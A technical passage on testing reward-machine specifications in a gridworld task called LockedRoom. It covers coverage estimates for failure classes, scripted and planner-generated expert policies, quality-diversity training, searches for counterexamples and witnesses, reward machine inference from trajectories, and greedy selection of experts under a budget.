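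New classes are common at the beginning and would quickly ruin such a bet, so Li and colleagues average over many bets with different sizes and starting times. They tested the method on recorded sessions of coding agents, with 538 categories of failure. The method needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that the probability of a new kind of failure was below 10%. LockedRoom has only 16 classes if the designer uses the four choices, so it should need far fewer runs.

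### What the estimate depends on

The definition of a class can change the result completely, as three ways of obtaining 40 runs show:

| Runs and classes | Classes that occur once | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Several experts, with classes based on their choices | 6 | 15% |
| The same runs, with every different action sequence as its own class | 40 | 100% |
| One expert that always drops the key, with classes based on its choices | 0 | 0% |

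In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) sorted recordings from wearable motion sensors into 14 activities, and then into 44 and 78 states by adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of the movement. With each finer division, a larger share of the same recordings fell into states with too few examples. For reward machines, classes should be just fine enough to separate runs on which a plausible formula could give different results.

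A run can also belong to several classes if the designer counts events, such as "the agent drops the key" and "the agent closes a door". All six rare events might then come from one unusual run, and an estimate of 6/40 would be far too high. Counting the runs that contain at least one event found in no other run gives 1/40, or 2.5%, in that case.

The 0% estimate in the last row of the table is accurate for that expert, which will keep dropping the key. *NOVA* (2026) notes that such an estimate applies only to the process currently generating the samples. It gives no information about a policy outside the pool, so the most rigid expert appears to have the most complete coverage.

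A set of policies from a covering array can be misleading in the same way. If eight experts with fixed choices record five runs each, every class occurs five times, and the estimate is 0% because of how the runs were assigned. The estimate is useful only if the policies vary from run to run and the designer picks one at random for each run instead of giving each policy a fixed number of runs.

The set of policies also has to stay the same while the designer collects the sample. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) studies fuzzers that use earlier discoveries to choose later inputs, which makes a given error more likely to turn up as testing goes on. The paper calls this adaptive bias and develops other estimators to deal with it. A designer who adds an expert because the set lacks some behavior changes the probabilities in a similar way, and should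 start a new count with the enlarged set.

Even a reliable low estimate does not justify accepting or rejecting a formula. For universal specifications, clean runs already give an upper bound on how often the sampled policies violate them. For persistence, the estimate helps the designer decide what to do when witnesses are missing. Further runs from the same experts may supply them if the estimate is high, but if it is close to zero, the designer needs an expert with a different strategy.

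## Producing and selecting expert policies

The most direct way to get an expert with a different strategy is to script one. Most of the work in a LockedRoom script is navigating between rooms, and the designer has to write that part only once. The four choices from earlier, such as keeping or dropping the key, can then be switches in the code. Each of the 16 combinations of settings gives a separate expert that follows its strategy in every run. But a designer who overlooked a case when checking the formulas may well overlook it again when writing the switches.

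Adding random actions to a script is not a substitute for adding a switch. Suppose a script always drops the key once the locked door is open, and the designer replaces 30% of its actions with random ones. Because the script chooses to drop the key at every step after the door opens, the agent can carry the key to the goal only if every action from then on is random and happens to be right. With seven possible actions, the probability of carrying the key along a particular ten-action route is (0.3/7)¹⁰, or about 2 in 100 trillion.

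A ready-made script may produce no data. The BabyAI bot can't solve the Farama Foundation's Key In Box level. The key is also in a box in Potteiger and colleagues' DroneSupplier, so a designer who relied on the bot there might get no completed runs. The designer would have to add a rule for opening boxes or get the expert another way.

### Asking a planner for several plans

A planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. A diverse planner returns several such sequences that differ in ways the user specifies. In *Diverse Planning with Simulators via Linear Temporal Logic*, Abdelwahed, Toniolo and colleagues (2025) built a diverse planner that needs only a simulator, a program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. It suits designers who can run an environment but have no symbolic model of its rules.

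The user first lists the features that matter, such as the order in which a plan achieves its goals. The values of these features make up the plan's behavior. The planner finds one plan, forbids its behavior and searches again, until it has the required number of plans or finds no new behavior. In LockedRoom, a feature could be whether the key is on the floor when the agent reaches the goal. If the first plan keeps the key, the second has to drop it, and vice versa.

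Abdelwahed and colleagues compared this planner with a simpler version that forbids only exact repeats of a plan, generating up to ten plans per problem with each. On the 73 problems that both versions solved, the full planner found 537 behaviors, or 7.4 per problem, and the simpler one found 195, or 2.7 per problem. The full planner took an average of 8.2 minutes per problem, and the simpler one took 24 seconds. The full planner produced all ten plans for only 78 of the 1,358 problems, compared with 179 for the simpler one. If LockedRoom took as long as these problems, the full planner would take about five hours on one processor core to produce ten plans for each of the 36 task variants.

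To save time, the first round of the search discards a state unless it contains a fact that is new on the path so far. An agent carrying the key out of its room crosses cells it has already visited, so this round discards the walk. The next round looks for new *pairs* of facts. It keeps the walk because "the agent holds the key" and "the agent is in this cell" have not been true together before.

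The search also discards any state it has visited before. If the agent puts the key down and picks it up again without moving, it returns to an earlier state, so the planner drops that path and would never produce an expert that does this on the way to the locked door. The designer can fix this by adding a state variable that records whether the agent has ever dropped the key, but as with scripts, someone has to think of the behavior first.

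### Training policies to differ

Quality-diversity search looks for many good policies that behave differently. *AutoQD* (2025) describes the behavior descriptor that this requires, a function that assigns each policy a position in a space of behaviors. As *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) explains, the algorithm divides this space into cells and keeps at most one policy per cell. It repeats four steps:

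1. Select some of the stored policies.
2. Change them slightly.
3. Run the new policies to measure their performance and their descriptors.
4. Store a new policy if its cell is empty or if it performs better than the policy already there.

With the four choices as the descriptor, LockedRoom has 16 cells. The designer doesn't have to program the strategies, but evaluating a round of 100 new policies for ten episodes each can take 190,000 steps. Each cell also keeps only its best policy, so differences within a cell are lost. For example, an expert that drops the key beside the locked door would compete for the same cell as one that carries it farther before dropping it.

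The search is also hard to start, because an untrained policy hardly ever reaches the locked door, let alone the later choice of what to do with the key. The designer could guide the search with rewards for subtasks, but these shouldn't come from the reward machine under test. With GPT-5's short door formula and the masks, for example, those rewards would leave every policy stuck in the first doorway. It is safer to start from a scripted expert or write separate subtask rewards.

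Newer methods make the search more efficient. *Structure-Conditioned Actor-Critic Branches for Quality-Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several that improve the stored policies with reinforcement learning instead of random changes. Some train one network that takes the desired descriptor as input, so the designer could request a policy that drops the key.

A simpler option is to add an entropy term to ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent maximizes the sum of r + λH over all steps, where r is the reward and H is the entropy of its action probabilities, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. In a deterministic environment without discounting, the best policy produces each trajectory with probability proportional to exp(R/λ), where R is the trajectory's total reward.

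Dropping the key takes three extra actions in the earlier example and lowers MiniGrid's reward by about 0.014. A run that drops the key is about a quarter as likely as the same run without the drop when λ = 0.01, and less than a millionth as likely when λ = 0.001. But a run with three useless "done" actions loses the same 0.014, and there are over 11,000 ways to insert them in a run of 40 steps. Most of the added variety is therefore irrelevant to the formulas. If the designer can name the missing behavior, a small bonus for it works better. For example, a bonus of 0.05 for reaching the goal with the key on the floor exceeds the 0.014 lost by dropping it.

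### Training policies to find violations and witnesses

A designer can also reward a policy for producing a counterexample to a universal specification or a witness for persistence.

The reward depends on the history of the run, so defining it requires a small, separate reward machine. In the search for a violation of completion correctness, this machine starts in a state that means "ψⁱ has not been true yet". If ψⁱ becomes true, the episode ends without a reward. If the agent reaches the goal first, it receives a reward of 1, and the run is a counterexample. In the search for a persistence witness, the machine ends the episode without a reward as soon as any completion formula becomes false, and gives a reward of 1 when the agent reaches the goal.

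A run that earns the reward shows that an agent can finish the task while violating the specification, but a flat training curve could mean either that no such run exists or that the agent never got close to one. When Potteiger and colleagues rewarded agents only for finishing LockedRoom, the agents stayed near zero, and runs that both finish and violate a specification are even rarer.

It helps to reward near misses. In the earlier gripper example, the gripper moves 3 cm per step, counts as near the target within 7 cm, and delivers the block within 5 cm. If d(t) is the block's distance from the target in centimeters, object-proximity correctness fails when d(t) > 7 and d(t+1) ≤ 5. The designer can reward the policy for the largest value in a run of

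min(d(t) − 7, 5 − d(t+1))

A move from 6.5 to 3.5 cm gives −0.5, one from 9 to 6 cm gives −1, and one from 7.5 to 4.5 cm gives 0.5, which is a violation. The policy can therefore improve gradually toward the narrow range of distances where the formula is wrong.

For persistence, the designer can continue training an expert that already finishes the task. The key-dropping expert only has to learn to stop dropping the key, which is much easier than learning the whole task. Agents that train with the reward machine may also supply witnesses, because the original LockedRoom formulas penalize dropping the key.

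LockedRoom has nine specifications to search in this way, two for the correctness of each of the four subtasks and one for persistence. Each needs its own training run, and a repaired formula needs new runs. Z3 ran the same nine checks in about 22 minutes, so this kind of search makes sense only where no symbolic model exists.

Given a model, some planners can also search for a witness directly. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) uses a planner to generate possible political and economic futures under constraints on the whole sequence of events. In its oil-crisis example, an embargo can be in force only while the oil producers are united. The corresponding constraint in LockedRoom would be that the agent never lets go of the key after picking it up.

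### Following the machine's structure

The reward machine's structure shows which behaviors are missing from the data. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) uses the structure this way, but to learn machines, not to test them. Its system, Prob-IRM, alternates between training an agent with the current machine and learning a better machine from the agent's runs. Because the labels come from unreliable sensors, Prob-IRM can't treat every run that contradicts the machine as proof of an error.

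Parac and colleagues point out that an agent exploiting a reward machine produces near-optimal runs. It may always reach the goal by the same route and rarely fail, which leaves few examples of other routes or of failures. The system gives little weight to rare examples because they could be sensor errors, so it might then forget parts of the task it had already learned.

The system therefore generates extra examples from the current machine. It lists every path from the initial state to success or failure, forms all subsequences of the conditions along each path, and turns each subsequence into a sequence of labels. In a task where the agent visits A, B, C and D in order, and some of these places can coincide, the machine has four paths to success, one of which has three conditions and yields seven sequences. In a task with colored balls and sensors that were right 80% of the time, agents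 learned substantially faster with these extra examples.

A tester can't use such examples directly. The formulas under test take states as input, such as the positions of doors and keys, but a generated example contains only labels. It may also describe something that can't happen in the environment. The designer can still use the list of paths to choose which runs to record.

In LockedRoom, the tree can return from a later subtask to an earlier one in six ways, and the four experts from the previous section produce three of them. The other three are easy to script:

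- The agent opens the first door and closes it again before it picks up the key, which takes the tree from subtask 2 back to subtask 1.
- The agent unlocks the locked door, then goes back and closes the door of the key's room, which takes the tree from subtask 4 to subtask 1.
- The agent opens the locked door and closes it again, which takes the tree from subtask 4 to subtask 3.

After each of these detours, the agent can still complete the task. If the tree doesn't return to the expected subtask in one of these runs, the designer knows which formula to check.

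### Which trajectories tell machines apart

Some trajectories are far more informative than others. Two related papers study this for learning an unknown reward machine from an expert's behavior. The first, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025), assumes that the learner knows the labels and the expert's action probabilities after each history, but not the rewards or the machine's states.

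Their method relies on differences in the expert's behavior. If the expert acts differently in the same cell after two histories, the machine must be in a different state after each. A solver then searches for machines that reach different states for every such pair of histories. In one task, an agent patrols four rooms in order on a grid with 16 cells. With all histories of up to six labels, only six solutions remained, and they differed only in the numbering of the machine's states.

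Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of length |S|u² are enough to learn a machine that leads to the same optimal behavior as the true one, where |S| is the number of environment states and u is an upper limit on the number of machine states. They compare the true machine and a candidate by running them side by side. The environment's state and the states of the two machines can form at most |S|u² combinations. A longer trajectory must repeat one of them, and cutting out the part between the repeats doesn't change where either machine ends up. So if a pair of long histories rules out the candidate, a pair of short ones does too.

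The patrol task has four machine states, so the guaranteed length is 16 × 4² = 256, far more than the six steps the task needed. For LockedRoom, the formula gives hundreds of millions of steps, because the agent's position, the key's position and the door states combine into tens of millions of environment states. Episodes end after 190 steps, so in practice the theorem doesn't help decide how many demonstrations to record.

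In another example from the same paper, the expert's behavior is not enough to identify a single reward machine. A robot has to stack blocks in one arrangement and then another, without passing through a forbidden arrangement in between. If it succeeds, it receives a reward of 1 forever. If it passes through the forbidden arrangement, it receives 0.2 once and then nothing. In both cases its later actions don't affect the reward, so the optimal policy acts at random. The expert therefore behaves the same way after either route, and over 1,000 machines with up to four states fitted the data. A designer testing a machine has an advantage here, because the designer can decide that a route is bad rather than infer it from the expert's actions.

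In the second paper, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, the learner doesn't know the labels either. In the patrol task, all histories of up to nine steps gave 414 million pairs that the machine must keep apart, which took up almost 25 gigabytes. The method therefore starts with short histories and chooses which longer ones to ask about:

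1. It takes a sample of the machines that still fit the data.
2. It generates pairs of longer trajectories that end in the same environment state.
3. For each pair, it counts how many of the sampled machines end in the same machine state after both trajectories, and how many end in different ones. The smaller of the two counts is the pair's score.
4. It queries the expert's policy on the 250 pairs with the highest scores. If the expert acts differently after the two trajectories, every machine that ends in the same state after both is ruled out.
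5. It repeats the process with trajectories one step longer.

The best possible pair of trajectories divides the candidates in half. But if the expert acts the same way after both, the pair rules out no candidates, because different machine states can lead to the same actions.

In the patrol task, the method started with 1,152 candidates, and the correct answer was a set of 36 that differed only in naming. With samples of 200 machines, 96.6% of 30 trials had reached this set by trajectory length 13. With randomly chosen pairs, an average of 378 candidates remained at that length. In a second task, where a robot carries goods between two places, the active method succeeded in all 15 trials by length 12 with samples of 100 machines. Random pairs had ruled out almost no candidates even at length 20.

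Halving the candidates five times would reduce them from 1,152 to 36, but the method used up to 1,750 queries in the patrol task. It also needs access to the expert's action probabilities after any trajectory, including ones the expert would never follow. A scripted expert may not have sensible probabilities for those trajectories.

For testing, the useful idea is to choose runs on which plausible formulas disagree. Take three versions of the completion formula for the key: "the agent holds the key", the same with "or the locked door is open", and the same with "or the locked door is not locked". They agree whenever the agent holds the key. When the key is on the floor, their values are:

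| State of the locked door | Holds the key | … or door open | … or door not locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| locked | false | false | false |
| closed but unlocked | false | false | true |
| open | false | true | true |

No number of runs from an expert that keeps the key after unlocking the door will distinguish the three specifications. One run is enough if the agent opens the door, drops the key and then closes the door again, but the designer still has to check the specifications on that run to find out which one is right.

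### Choosing experts under a budget

When there are too many candidate experts to record in full, the designer can run a few short trials of each to see which behaviors it covers. The greedy method picks the expert that covers the most behaviors, then the one that adds the most new behaviors, and so on.

Suppose there are ten behaviors, three experts and a budget for two of them.

| Expert | Behaviors covered |
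|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 |
| C | 4, 5, 6, 9, 10 |

The greedy method picks A first because A covers six behaviors. Adding either B or C then covers two more, for a total of eight, but B and C together cover all ten.

The greedy method can't do much worse than this. Let k be the number of experts the designer can pick, and let M be the largest number of behaviors that any k experts cover. If the greedy picks so far cover m behaviors, the k experts in the best set together cover at least M − m others. At least one of them must add (M − m)/k or more, and the greedy method picks an expert that adds at least as much. Each pick therefore reduces the shortfall to at most 1 − 1/k of its previous size, and after k picks the greedy set covers at least

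(1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ) · M

For k = 2, this is 75% of M, or 7.5 behaviors in the example, so eight is almost the worst possible result. As k grows, the guaranteed share falls toward 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, but never below it.

The guarantee has three conditions:

- **Adding an expert never reduces the value of the set, and it adds no more to a large set than to a smaller one contained in it.** Counting covered behaviors satisfies this. A rule that gives credit only for ten witnesses doesn't, because the first nine are worth nothing and the tenth is worth everything. The designer can count the witnesses up to a maximum of ten instead.
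- **All experts cost the same.** Suppose the budget is ten hours, one expert covers two behaviors in one hour, and another covers ten in ten hours. Picking by behaviors per hour selects the first expert, after which there isn't enough time left for the second.
- **The designer knows what each expert covers.** Trial runs may miss a behavior that an expert shows only occasionally.

In their paper on planning with simulators, Abdelwahed and colleagues mention a greedy method that maximizes the sum of pairwise distances between plans. The 63% guarantee doesn't apply to that sum, because each new plan adds its distance to every plan already in the set, so later plans can add more than earlier ones.

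For small problems, the designer doesn't need the greedy method. There are only 1,820 ways to choose four of LockedRoom's 16 scripted experts, and a computer can compare them all in an instant. With either method, the policy that undoes nothing should be in the set from the start.

### Runs that never finish

Methods that reward variety can produce many policies that behave differently but don't complete the task. Runs of these policies satisfy "if the task is complete, then …" requirements only vacuously. The designer therefore needs to set a minimum level of competence that a run must reach before it counts as expert data.

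The usual measure of coverage in quality-diversity search has no such floor and counts a cell as filled however badly its policy performs. Suppose all 16 cells of LockedRoom contain a policy, but each policy finishes only 5% of its runs. With ten runs per policy, the designer has 160 runs, of which about eight are complete. If none violates completion correctness, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is 1.9% when the designer counts all 160 runs, but 31% when the designer counts only the eight complete ones.

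Diverse planners normally avoid this problem because every plan has to reach the goal. In *Polyscene*, however, Abdelwahed and colleagues removed the goal to explore possible futures, and limited only the number of events. With six countries and up to five events, the planner found eight different outcomes. A designer who removed the goal from LockedRoom in the same way would get varied runs for the non-triviality checks, but few that could serve as expert runs.

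The floor should apply to each run instead of each policy. If a policy finishes 30% of its runs, the finished runs are as valid as a perfect expert's, and getting ten takes about 33 runs. The designer should also keep the unfinished runs for object-proximity correctness, which doesn't depend on reaching the goal.

The floor should also require only that a run reach the goal, whatever its reward. In LockedRoom, an expert that finishes in 50 steps earns 0.76, while one that takes 60 more steps to close doors and put down the key earns 0.48. Keeping only runs above 0.7 would discard the behaviors that the second expert was included to provide.
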